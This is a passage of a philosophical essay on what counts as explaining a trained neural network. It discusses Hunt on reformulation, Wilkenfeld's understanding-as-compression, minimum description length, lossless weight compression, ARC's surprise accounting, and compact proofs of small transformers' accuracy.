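If all three are true, explanationism is false. The symmetry argument also covers more cases. Eight molecules at the corners of a cube have the same symmetry as six on the axes, so the orbitals must again split into a set of three and a set of two. A chemist who wants the energies now needs only two numbers, one for each level, instead of 25. Symmetry alone doesn't determine which level is higher, so the calculation is still useful for some questions.

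An explanationist could reject the first premise. Michael Strevens holds that an explanation should include only what makes a difference to the result. The exact charges and distances make no difference to the number of levels, so on his view only the group-theoretic argument would count as an explanation. The difference in understanding would then come from a difference in explanation. Hunt replies that we can easily check what each method requires us to know, but it is much harder to show that the world contains the strict kind of explanatory relevance Strevens describes. That seems a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Strevens is wrong.

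The objection has less force when two formulations translate into each other without loss. Physicists can write the laws of classical mechanics in a Lagrangian form, which uses positions and velocities, or a Hamiltonian form, which uses positions and momenta. The two forms are provably equivalent in a large class of cases. But if a system has a suitable symmetry, the Hamiltonian form lets physicists replace one momentum with a constant and ignore the matching position, while the corresponding velocity remains a variable in the Lagrangian form. Some philosophers respond that one form must be closer to how the world really is, but they disagree about which. Hunt reports that Jill North favours the Hamiltonian and Erik Curiel the Lagrangian.

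Another objection is that switching to the Hamiltonian form improves our grasp of the mathematics, but not of why a pendulum swings as it does. Hunt answers that we can only grasp an explanation by representing it somehow, so a nontrivial change in how we understand the explanation also changes how we understand what it explains. An explanationist might well object that this assumes the point in dispute.

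For networks, the two sides will often prefer the same reformulation. When explaining the ten-weight network's accuracy, Strevens could favour the subtraction over the list of four regions because the sign of the first input makes no difference to the result, and Hunt could do so because we don't need to know that sign. They would disagree about whether the subtraction is a better explanation or a better way to understand the same explanation.

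### Arabic and Roman numerals

Arithmetic gives the clearest example of a change in what we need to know. Hunt imagines a lecture hall with 21 rows of 16 seats. With Arabic numerals, we multiply 16 by the 1 and the 2 in 21, shift the second result one place to the left, and add 16 and 320 to get 336. Anyone who can add and knows the 100 products of single digits can multiply any two whole numbers this way.

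In Roman numerals, the problem is XVI times XXI. A symbol has the same value wherever it stands (if we write four as IIII), so there are no places to shift. We instead multiply each symbol of one number by each symbol of the other:

- X times XXI gives C, C and X.
- V times XXI gives L, L and V.
- I times XXI gives X, X and I.

Together these make two Cs, two Ls, three Xs, a V and an I. Two Ls make another C, so the answer is CCCXXXVI, or 336. This method requires 49 products of pairs of symbols and seven rules for simplifying, such as replacing IIIII with V, and more for very large numbers. The Roman method involves fewer products to memorise, so Hunt's point is that Arabic numerals need different knowledge, rather than less, and support a different plan for solving the problem.

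Suppose we kept Arabic numerals but wrote V in place of every 5, so that 15 became 1V. This would be a trivial notational variant, because each step of a multiplication would stay the same.

Whether a reformulation is just a relabeling can depend on what we want to explain. If we want to know whether a disease affects less than 5% of people, it makes no real difference whether the rate is written as a decimal or a fraction. If we want to know how many people in 1,000 have the disease, 6/1,000 gives the answer directly, while 0.006 has to be converted first. Similarly, reordering a network's neurons is just a relabeling if we want to explain the network's accuracy. But if we want to know which neurons are rarely active, sorting them by how often they are active lets us see this at a glance.

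### Is it only convenience?

The obvious objection is that these reformulations only save effort. Without them, we can still solve the bird puzzle by adding up the trips, count nickel's energy levels by calculating the energies, and multiply in Roman numerals. On this view, a good reformulation is like a faster computer and just gives us the same answers sooner.

Hunt first replies that trivial variants can also differ greatly in convenience. Most people read mirror writing slowly, although it contains the same words. The 1959 English translation of Eugene Wigner's book on group theory and atomic spectra replaced left-handed coordinates with right-handed ones to make the book easier to follow, but the physics and the reasoning stayed the same. If convenience made a reformulation significant, this change of coordinates would count as significant, but hardly anyone thinks it improved our understanding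 of atoms.

Convenience also depends on the person and the tools. A chemist who has good software and has never studied group theory may find it easier to calculate nickel's energies than to use symmetry. The symmetry is still enough to determine the number of levels, whoever does the work. Henk de Regt ties understanding to people's skill in using a theory, but Hunt attributes the difference to the formulation itself. By Hunt's standard, running the same program on a faster computer adds no understanding because the steps don't change, though finding a program that needs fewer steps can add some.

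Hunt also argues that finding out what each problem requires is part of the aim of science, not just a means to it. A complete science could solve any problem in its field, whatever information someone started from, and one formulation is rarely enough for that. Hunt's *On the Value of Reformulating* (accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*) again defends a middle position. Reformulating has a value beyond its practical benefits, and we can recognise this without claiming that the better formulation describes a deeper level of reality.

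These replies make a good case that ease and understanding are different. They also suggest that a reformulation can add something without stating a new fact, by changing which consequences we have to work out first. Hunt allows that the differences might disappear for a being that saw every logical consequence of its beliefs at once. Such a being could read the ten weights and immediately know that the network subtracts, whereas we have to work out consequences one at a time.

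However, Hunt's test is better at identifying relabelings than explanations. The full input-output table changes what we need to know, because we can read the output on (3, 5) from a single row without any weights. The decision tree for the forest network replaces the forward pass with a series of tests. Neither is a trivial variant by Hunt's test, yet neither does much to explain why a network is accurate.

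Hunt distinguishes a different understanding from a better one. On this account, calling one formulation better expresses a reasoned preference for it rather than reporting a further fact about it. We could compare formulations by how many candidate answers each lets us rule out, but Hunt is not optimistic about finding a general way to rank reformulations.

### Is the explanation in the network or on the page?

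So far, "explanation" has meant something that people write down, such as a derivation. Some philosophers use the word for something in the world instead. On the ontic conception, which Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver have defended, the explanation of an event is whatever produced it, such as a mechanism, and exists whether or not anyone has described it. On the epistemic conception, an explanation is a representation of what produced the event, in a form a person can grasp, such as an argument or a diagram.

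On the ontic conception, P, Q and their weights already are the explanation of the ten-weight network's accuracy. No reformulation can improve that explanation, though one may help people find it. On the epistemic conception, the weights, the list of regions and the subtraction are different representations, and one may be a better explanation than another.

Each conception has a problem when used alone. If the mechanism is the explanation, every network comes with a complete explanation of itself, which is as easy to obtain as a deduction of an output from the weights. If an explanation only has to make sense to people, a clear account of a mechanism that the network doesn't have might qualify. Craver argues that even a written explanation must refer to the facts that are actually responsible, because otherwise we could not tell it from a story that explains nothing. For this reason, Hunt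 treats the choice between the two conceptions as largely a matter of terminology.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself and not the larger system around it, which may include web search, special prompts or several networks working together.
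- **Ontic.** It refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" does not explain in this sense why a rod grew longer. An answer that does is that heat makes the rod's atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart.
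- **Falsifiable.** In the usual sense of the word, this means that some possible observation would show the explanation to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" in a slightly different sense, to ask whether the things an explanation mentions are real, so a written description can be ontic. Their third condition excludes some explanations that Hempel would accept, such as deducing that the rod expanded from the law about metals and the fact that someone heated it.

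An exact but useless rewriting can meet all four conditions. Suppose we list Q before P in the ten-weight network and write out the forward pass on (3, 5). This description is about the network, and the neurons and weights it mentions are real parts of that network. Each step leads to the next without a gap. The description would be proved wrong if the network gave a different output, or if Q had a different value at step two. Its values match the network's exactly at each stage, so it is also "explanatorily faithful" in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. But it only relabels the neurons and repeats the arithmetic, so it brings us no closer to knowing why the network is accurate.

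The conditions exclude some other rewritings. The full input-output table has no steps between input and output, so it isn't causal-mechanistic. The formula √(x²) fails as an account of the two-neuron network because that network never squares anything. But "it subtracts one input from the other" also fails, because it leaves out the neurons. We can repair it by adding that P stores the first number when it is positive, Q stores it when it is negative, and the next step subtracts it from the second number. The repaired version meets the conditions and explains the accuracy, but the conditions give us no reason to prefer it to the reordered forward pass.

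The reordered forward pass follows from the weights by simple arithmetic, and the subtraction follows from them by algebra. If we excluded the reordered forward pass as unfalsifiable because no experiment could refute it unless we had made a mistake, we would have to exclude the subtraction too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the four conditions as a test of whether an explanation is valid, but leave to separate work the question of what makes one valid explanation better than another. They hold that the answer depends partly on the concepts readers already have and on what readers want to do with the explanation. They also want explanations to describe the network's algorithm, whereas a written-out forward pass stays at the level of individual weights. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, they connect understanding with compression. Requiring an explanation to be shorter than what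 it replaces would exclude the reordered forward pass, which is the same length as the original.

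## Is a shorter description a better explanation?

A shorter description is often a better explanation, because we usually shorten a description by finding a pattern in what it describes. But some patterns in a network's weights only make them easier to store. So whether compression is a good test of an explanation depends on what we compress, and perhaps on who has to use the result.

### Understanding as compression

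Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, asks why we would say that a logic teacher understands logic better than a student who has just crammed for an exam. The student may be able to recite more facts, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has not memorised, but the teacher can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts and rules. Wilkenfeld also recalls a graduate student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic so he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost.

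On Wilkenfeld's account, understanding something means having compressed the information about it into a form that a mind can use. One person understands a thing better than another if they can produce more information that is useful in the context from a shorter, accurate description. For example, a reader who remembers that the ten-weight network "subtracts one input from the other" can work out its answer for any pair of numbers. Someone who memorises the 100-row table must remember much more and can answer fewer questions.

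A longer description sometimes seems to explain more. Physicists explain heat by the motion of huge numbers of molecules, which is far more complicated than saying that heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Wilkenfeld replies that nobody keeps all those motions in mind. A person who understands heat this way remembers some general principles about moving molecules and works out the details as needed.

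The shortest description of some data can also be a poor guide to new data. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points that lie close to a quadratic curve. A more complicated curve, with powers up to ten, may take less space to write down than the quadratic plus a list of its 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve then gives a better understanding of those 22 points only, but the quadratic is the better choice for predicting further points. Similarly, the shortest description of a network's answers on the training examples may be wrong about its answers on new inputs.

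### Bits for the model and bits for the data

Wilkenfeld measures compression with the minimum description length principle, a rule from information theory for choosing between models. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message from Alice to Bob. Both of them have a list of inputs x, and Alice wants to send the matching outputs y. She first sends a model θ, and then whatever else Bob needs to get the outputs exactly right. The length of her message in bits is

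L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(y | x).

L(θ) is the number of bits needed to state the model. Q_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the actual outputs, so the second term is smaller when the model predicts them well. An output with probability 1 takes no bits, one with probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability ¼ takes two. The best model has the smallest total.

Suppose Alice wants to send the ten-weight network's answers on the 90 pairs of unequal whole numbers from 1 to 10. Each answer is "first" or "second", so without a model she needs 90 bits. If she sends the rule "pick the smaller number", the answers need no additional bits, so the total is the length of the rule.

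She could also send a cruder rule that ignores the second number and answers "first" if the first number is 5 or less, and "second" otherwise. This rule matches the network on 70 of the 90 pairs. If the model gives each of its guesses a probability of 7/9, every correct guess takes 0.36 bits and every wrong one takes 2.17, for a total of about 69 bits. The cruder rule is therefore worth sending only if it takes at least 69 fewer bits to state than the exact one.

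With whole numbers from 1 to 100, the list of answers grows to 9,900 bits, while "pick the smaller number" stays the same length. So the principle favours general rules more strongly as the number of cases grows.

The length of a model also depends on the code that Alice and Bob have agreed on. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives simple examples. Picking one of nine candidates takes log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.2, if the code gives them all the same length. For an endless list of candidates, one possible code takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits to pick the one in position k. The first candidate then takes 1 bit and the thousandth about 21, so a candidate's length depends on where someone put it in the list.

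Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. The mathematical reason is that, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes, a two-part code can be specified in many ways, but the shortest total lengths under any two "universal" codes differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With enough data, the constant hardly matters. But it could easily be larger than the difference in length between two short descriptions of a small network.

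### A smaller file with the same network in it

Engineers compress networks to save memory, and some of their methods lose no information. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes a format called DFloat11 that reduces the language model Llama-3.1-405B from 811.71 to 551.22 gigabytes, and a smaller version with 8 billion weights from 16.06 to 11.24 gigabytes. The compressed models' outputs are bit-for-bit identical to the originals'.

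A shorter exact description is not always a better explanation. DFloat11 shortens the exact description of a single model by 260 gigabytes, or about two trillion bits, but someone who compresses Llama this way learns nothing about why it answers a question as it does.

The savings come from the way computers store numbers. Each weight in a large language model typically takes 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which is the weight's approximate size as a power of two, and seven give the finer digits, called the mantissa. For example, −0.15625 is −1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent is −3.

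Zhang and colleagues found that the signs and mantissas of trained weights are spread almost evenly over their possible values, which leaves little to compress. But only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and some are much more common than others, so an exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information rather than 8. DFloat11 gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, which reduces the average weight to about 11 bits.

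This happens because most of the weights are roughly similar in size, which is true of many collections of numbers. In a standard bell curve, about three-quarters of the numbers have absolute values between ¼ and 2, a range covered by three exponents. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a limit on how much information the exponents can carry for a family of bell-shaped and heavy-tailed distributions.

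Weights don't have to come from a trained network to be compressible. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LCT* that the exponents of random numbers drawn from a bell curve carry 2.545 bits each. They measured between 2.58 and 2.70 bits in the largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a trained language model, so the random numbers' exponents are slightly more compressible than those of the trained weights.

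The pattern also differs little from one trained network to another. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) compressed Microsoft's language model Phi-4 using code tables prepared from another language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The compressed model took up 19.68 gigabytes, compared with 19.40 with tables made for Phi-4 itself.

Imagine shuffling all the weights that DFloat11 compresses, so that each one ends up in a random place. Each exponent would occur exactly as often as before, so the compressed file would be about the same size, but the network would produce nonsense. What a network does depends on which weight goes where, and DFloat11 gets its savings without using that information. (Bravo and colleagues do make some use of position. By coding neighbouring exponents in pairs, they found they could save up to 0.235 bits per exponent.)

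Wilkenfeld anticipates cases like this one. If a proof happens to contain a string of similar symbols, a computer can store the proof more compactly, but remembering the string wouldn't help anyone understand the proof. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding is something people have, so compression counts only if people can use it to rebuild the information.

This raises the suspicion that the account needs only usefulness, not compression. Wilkenfeld replies that it would be odd to treat someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory as equal to someone who can derive whole new proofs. If we care how much a person can produce from what they have stored, we already care about compression.

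That is a good reason to prefer the shorter of two descriptions that people can use. But DFloat11 would have a problem even if people could unpack its files. The fact that most of a network's weights are of similar size is short, accurate and easy to understand and remember, but it doesn't help us work out what the network will do. Wilkenfeld's definition can exclude this fact because it requires information of a kind that is useful in the context, but that requirement is separate from length.

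### A recipe for the weights

Some networks have an exact description far shorter than any that DFloat11 produces. Yang and colleagues describe a second way for Alice to send her outputs, called a prequential code. She and Bob first agree on the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Alice then sends the outputs in blocks. After each block, Bob trains the network on everything he has received and uses it to predict the next block, so Alice sends only the bits he needs to correct his predictions. At the end, Bob trains on the full set and obtains the same weights as Alice without her sending him any of them.

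If a program generates the training examples, as is common with toy networks, Alice doesn't need to send the outputs either. She can send the training program and its random seed, and Bob can rebuild every weight from them if his computer repeats each step exactly. A few pages of code could therefore describe a network of any size.

The recipe explains how the weights came to have their values, but not how the trained network computes its answers. Bob could follow every step and still not know how it does that. Wilkenfeld similarly points out that a person who only knows which button starts a program that generates predictions understands little or nothing of what the program predicts.

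The length of such a message can still help predict whether a network will generalise, although it does not explain how the network does so. Yang and colleagues calculate the regret, which is the number of extra bits Alice sends because Bob does not start with the fully trained network. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, the regret had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. Networks with a lower regret therefore tended to generalise better.

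### Surprise accounting

DFloat11 and the training recipe both shorten the description of the weights, when what we wanted to explain was the network's behaviour. Jacob Hilton proposed a method that measures compression of the behaviour instead, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The method scores an explanation by adding two numbers of bits:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

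The first number counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, which are things that had to be a certain way but might not have been. The second measures how unlikely the fact would still be if we knew only the explanation. As in the two-part formula, an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits.

On this measure, DFloat11 does not help explain a network's accuracy. Stating that the exponents are unevenly distributed takes some bits and leaves the accuracy just as surprising.

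ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit, which calculates with the values TRUE and FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves, which both receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those four results, and one gate combines the remaining two. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some of the wires have NOT gates, and the whole arrangement looks random.

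Eight inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the circuit outputs TRUE on every one of them. We want to know why. The total surprise falls as we notice more about the circuit:

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
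| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With **no explanation**, we know nothing about the circuit, so we would consider TRUE and FALSE equally likely for each output. Each of the 256 TRUE outputs therefore carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four input combinations, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE ¾ of the time. Each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. This observation removes more than half of the surprise, but it proves nothing, since an OR gate can also output FALSE.

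Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, making 15 pairs. In the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the seven pairs further along, either both wires have one or neither does. Recording whether the two wires differ or match takes one bit for each pair.

As a result, the two halves tend to disagree. At the inputs they always disagree, which is a correlation of −1. Roughly speaking, the disagreement survives a pair of gates if one is an AND and the other an OR, and disappears if both are the same. We haven't yet looked at whether the other gates are ANDs or ORs, so each case is equally likely and the correlation halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. Two inputs that tend to disagree are less likely to both be FALSE, so the final OR gate outputs TRUE with a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. This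 reduces the remaining surprise by about 15.08 bits, but the observation adds 15 bits to the description, so the total is only about 0.08 bits shorter.

**The pattern of AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying the seven such pairs takes seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Reversing the inputs and swapping every AND with an OR therefore reverses the output, so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One half must then be TRUE, which is enough to make the final OR gate output TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

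The NOT pattern barely shortened the description by itself, but it was essential to the final explanation. Someone who kept only the observations that greatly shortened the description might have dropped it and never reached 23 bits.

### When to stop looking

A lower total surprise shows that one explanation is better than another, but doesn't rule out an even better one. Hilton suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

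We can do this for the circuit because Hilton describes how he built it. He randomly chose the seven gates in the top half and whether each of their 14 inputs had a NOT gate. He then made a negated copy for the bottom half and joined the two halves with an OR gate.

The seven gates and 14 possible NOT gates in the bottom half had to follow from the top half. The final gate had to be an OR, and its two inputs had to either both have a NOT gate or both lack one. That makes 7 + 14 + 1 + 1 = 23 choices between two options, or 23 bits. This equals the total surprise, so any further pattern would have to be an accident.

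The optimisation is much harder to count for a trained network, because training makes many small adjustments and nobody chooses the weights one by one. The comparison is easiest to make when we already know how something was built, but we also need it least then. ARC proposed searching for the explanation in parallel with training, partly to take account of how training had shaped the network.

### When is a lookup table good enough?

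ARC applies the same reasoning to networks that have memorised a set of facts. A lookup table may or may not be a valid explanation of such a network's behaviour. An explanation that uses the way the network generalises is better if it has a lower total surprise. If no explanation has a lower total, ARC says the lookup table "is good enough".

For pure memorisation, this is reasonable. Suppose a network has learned the results of 1,000 coin flips. The results have no pattern, so no rule can predict the 517th from the others. The network outputs "heads" for that flip because that was the result in its training data, and there is nothing more to find out about why it isn't "tails". After trying to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, a team at Google DeepMind also considered how memorisation limits which kinds of explanation are possible.

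But a table that is good enough may explain very little. We could have written out the Boolean circuit's 256 outputs as a table, which would take 256 bits and leave no surprise. The total is the same with no explanation at all, when all 256 bits are surprise. So when ARC's method accepts a lookup table, we can stop searching, but we haven't necessarily gained any insight.

The verdict also applies only to the results themselves. There could still be interesting answers to separate questions, such as where the network stores the 517th result and which other results it would lose if someone deleted a neuron.

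Very small circuits are a harder case for the method. Suppose we build one in the same way as ARC's but with only two inputs, A and B. The top half could be "A and B", and the bottom half "(not A) or (not B)". The circuit always outputs TRUE for exactly the same reason as the larger one. Counting as before, the full explanation takes 5 bits: one for the final gate, three for the pairs of wires and one for the pair of gates. But a table needs only 4 bits, one for each combination of inputs. Using only the fact that the final gate is an OR takes even fewer, 1 + 4 × 0.415 ≈ 2.66 bits.

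The method therefore ranks a complete proof below a table, and both below an observation that doesn't establish whether the output is ever FALSE. This seems wrong, since only the proof shows why the circuit must always output TRUE.

One could defend the ranking on the grounds that there was little to be surprised about. A two-input circuit with randomly chosen gates has a 5 in 32 chance, or about one in six, of always outputting TRUE, and the full explanation relies on a more unusual coincidence than that. This does show that such circuits are fairly common, but we asked why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE, and the explanation doesn't become worse because other circuits do the same for other reasons. Total surprise seems to measure how much an explanation saves us over all the cases it covers. It is a good guide to which explanation is better when there are many cases, but it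 can mislead when there are only a few.

### What the count takes for granted

In the worked example, we already knew that the circuit always outputs TRUE, because we could check all 256 combinations. With a large network, we might only suspect that it never does a certain bad thing. Hilton suggests starting with a sample. If we had only established that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total, and we could then use it to show that the output is TRUE on all inputs.

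Surprise accounting also closely resembles the minimum description length principle, since both add the bits for a hypothesis to the bits it leaves unexplained. Hilton agrees that the basic idea is the same but says that they solve different problems. The minimum description length principle selects a model for a set of data. For the 256 inputs and their outputs, it selects the simplest model that fits, which ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE (if the model has to consist of gates, "A or (not A)" will do). In surprise accounting, the circuit is given and the aim is to explain why it behaves as it does.

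"It always says TRUE" can be an exact and extremely short description of a network, but if that is the fact we wanted to explain, it explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If we rewrite a network as the shortest program with the same outputs, we may lose the structure that produced them.

A more serious difficulty is that the number of bits depends on what else we think the circuit could have been. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds one bit only because ARC assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. It also assumes that each wire was as likely to have a NOT gate as to lack one. Hilton calls the set of possible circuits the reference class, and acknowledges that the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary.

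Suppose there were four equally likely kinds of gate instead of two. Noticing the final OR gate would then take two bits, as would each of the seven pairs of gates. With the 15 bits for the wires, the full explanation would take 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits. That is still far better than the alternatives, so assuming four kinds of gate instead of two makes little difference here.

But if we expected one in two circuits to have a bottom half that is a negated copy of its top half, we would need only one bit to state that ours does, and one more to specify the final OR gate. The full explanation would take 2 bits for a circuit of any size. For the two-input circuit, it would go from the worst of the three explanations to the best, although neither the circuit nor the explanation has changed.

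Someone who has seen many such circuits might well use the second reference class, and someone who has seen none might use ARC's. If we allow this, how good an explanation is depends partly on what the reader already expects. If we don't, we need a reason to prefer one reference class, and it is far from obvious what the alternatives to a trained network's weights should be. Hilton wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some "subjective" ones that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities. In 2024 he described the core issue as unresolved. ARC has since made a different idea, the matching sampling principle, central to its research. It concerns how well one can estimate a network's behaviour from its structure.

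## Does understanding show in what can be proved or estimated?

If we understand how a network works, some questions about it should be easier to answer. To find out how accurate the ten-weight network is on whole numbers from 1 to 10, we can run it on all 90 pairs of unequal numbers. If we know that it subtracts one input from the other, we can work out its accuracy with a few lines of algebra instead, and the same algebra covers whole numbers up to 1,000. Reordering the neurons doesn't reduce the number of runs we need.

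One possible test is similar to compression, but it measures the length of a calculation instead of the length of a description. A reformulation passes if we can use it to work out something about the network, such as its accuracy, with less computation than checking every case would take. One version of the test requires a proof, and another requires only a good estimate.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

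Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the stricter version on small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

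Each network has 8,320 weights. It represents every number it reads as a list of 32 values and adds another list that marks the number's position. A part called an attention head then divides one unit of attention among the four numbers, based on each number and the last number in the sequence. The head mixes information from the four numbers in these proportions, and the network adds the mixture to the last number's list. It then scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

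The weights form several matrices, which the network applies one after another. Gross and colleagues multiply these matrices together in advance, a step that researchers call path expansion. It splits the network into five tables:

- a 64 × 64 table of how strongly each possible last number attends to each other number
- a 64 × 64 table of how attending to a number changes the score of each answer
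- a 64 × 64 table of how the last number changes the scores directly, without the attention head
- two small tables for the effects of position

The expansion is exact, so looking up the right table entries for an input and combining them gives the network's own scores. But the expansion works the same way for every network with this architecture, even one with random weights, so it can't by itself explain why these networks find the largest number. Someone has to read the tables to work that out.

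In the first table, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number that receives it. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by about 3.4, so if a sequence contains 40 and 38, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention. In the second table, the largest entry in almost every row is on the diagonal, so attending to 40 mainly raises the score of the answer 40. The exceptions are numbers below about 7, which rarely matter because at least one of the four numbers in a sequence is usually bigger. The other tables have little effect. When Gross and colleagues removed the influence of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

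So the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. Unlike the five tables, this description is only approximately true, but it explains why the network is accurate.

### Longer and shorter proofs

The proofs have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever its weights are. The second is the calculation itself, carried out on the weights of one network. Since the general argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 strategies, which fall into three groups. The last row of this table shows one of the better strategies in its group:

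| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Only the network's outputs | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The separate tables | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | The tables and the patterns in them | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million of them, and counts the correct answers.

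The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input (12, 5, 40, 30), the effect of attending to a mixture of 12s and 5s lies between the effects of attending to either alone. So the proof only needs to check simpler sequences made from the same numbers, such as (12, 12, 40, 30) and (5, 5, 40, 30). Each contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all of these sequences, it must be right on the original. The proof is called cubic because there are at most 64³ such combinations. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

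Gross and colleagues found by reading the tables that numbers well below the largest get very little attention. The sub-cubic proofs also use this finding. They treat all such numbers together and assume the most harmful one is present, which reduces the number of operations by another factor of 16.

The guarantees fall because a proof must count an input as wrong unless it shows that the network gets that input right. The sub-cubic proof in the table fails to show this for about 30% of inputs, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

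The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows quickly with the size of the problem. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, the paper's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of values someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour fully, if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure is true. Brute force leaves a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 2³⁰ values. The five tables of the cubic proof have 3 × 4,096 + 2 × 256 = 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

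This is different from the length of a description. The weights describe the network completely in only 8,320 numbers, but without some insight into what they do, we can only prove things about its accuracy by running every input.

Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding saves work. They also tended to give worse guarantees. But when Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind, more accurate understanding went with better guarantees. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the first table with its single strongest pattern, and these gave better guarantees for networks in which that pattern was more dominant, because the simplified description was closer to the truth.

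The study gives better evidence that understanding shortens proofs than that short proofs produce understanding. Gross and colleagues had worked out how the networks find the largest number before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also found no shortcut for the second table, which they could bound only by multiplying it out in full. They suspect they found none because they don't understand how the matrices behind the table copy 64 numbers through lists of only 32 values.

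### Why the guarantees are so weak

Suppose 100 small errors each push a total up or down by 1. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about 10. But a proof has to allow for an error of 100 unless it can rule out the case where all the errors push the same way.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. The first table is the product of four matrices. When they replaced each matrix with its strongest pattern and assumed the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the leftovers don't build up, but the proof was meant to avoid that multiplication. In another group of proofs, a crude bound on the leftovers in the third table reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%,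 or about 57 of the 17 million inputs.

ARC, which supported the study, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof must account for every way a network's parts could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. To dismiss these, we would have to prove that they have no hidden pattern, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of π's digits are zeros, though hardly anyone doubts it.

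ARC proposes instead to assume that there is no pattern until someone points one out. For example, we know of no pattern in the digits of π, so our best guess is that one in ten is a zero. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation, and accepts that a later discovery might overturn it. Researchers already reason this way when they trace a connection between two neurons that detect curves. They assume without proof that no third neuron cancels the effect.

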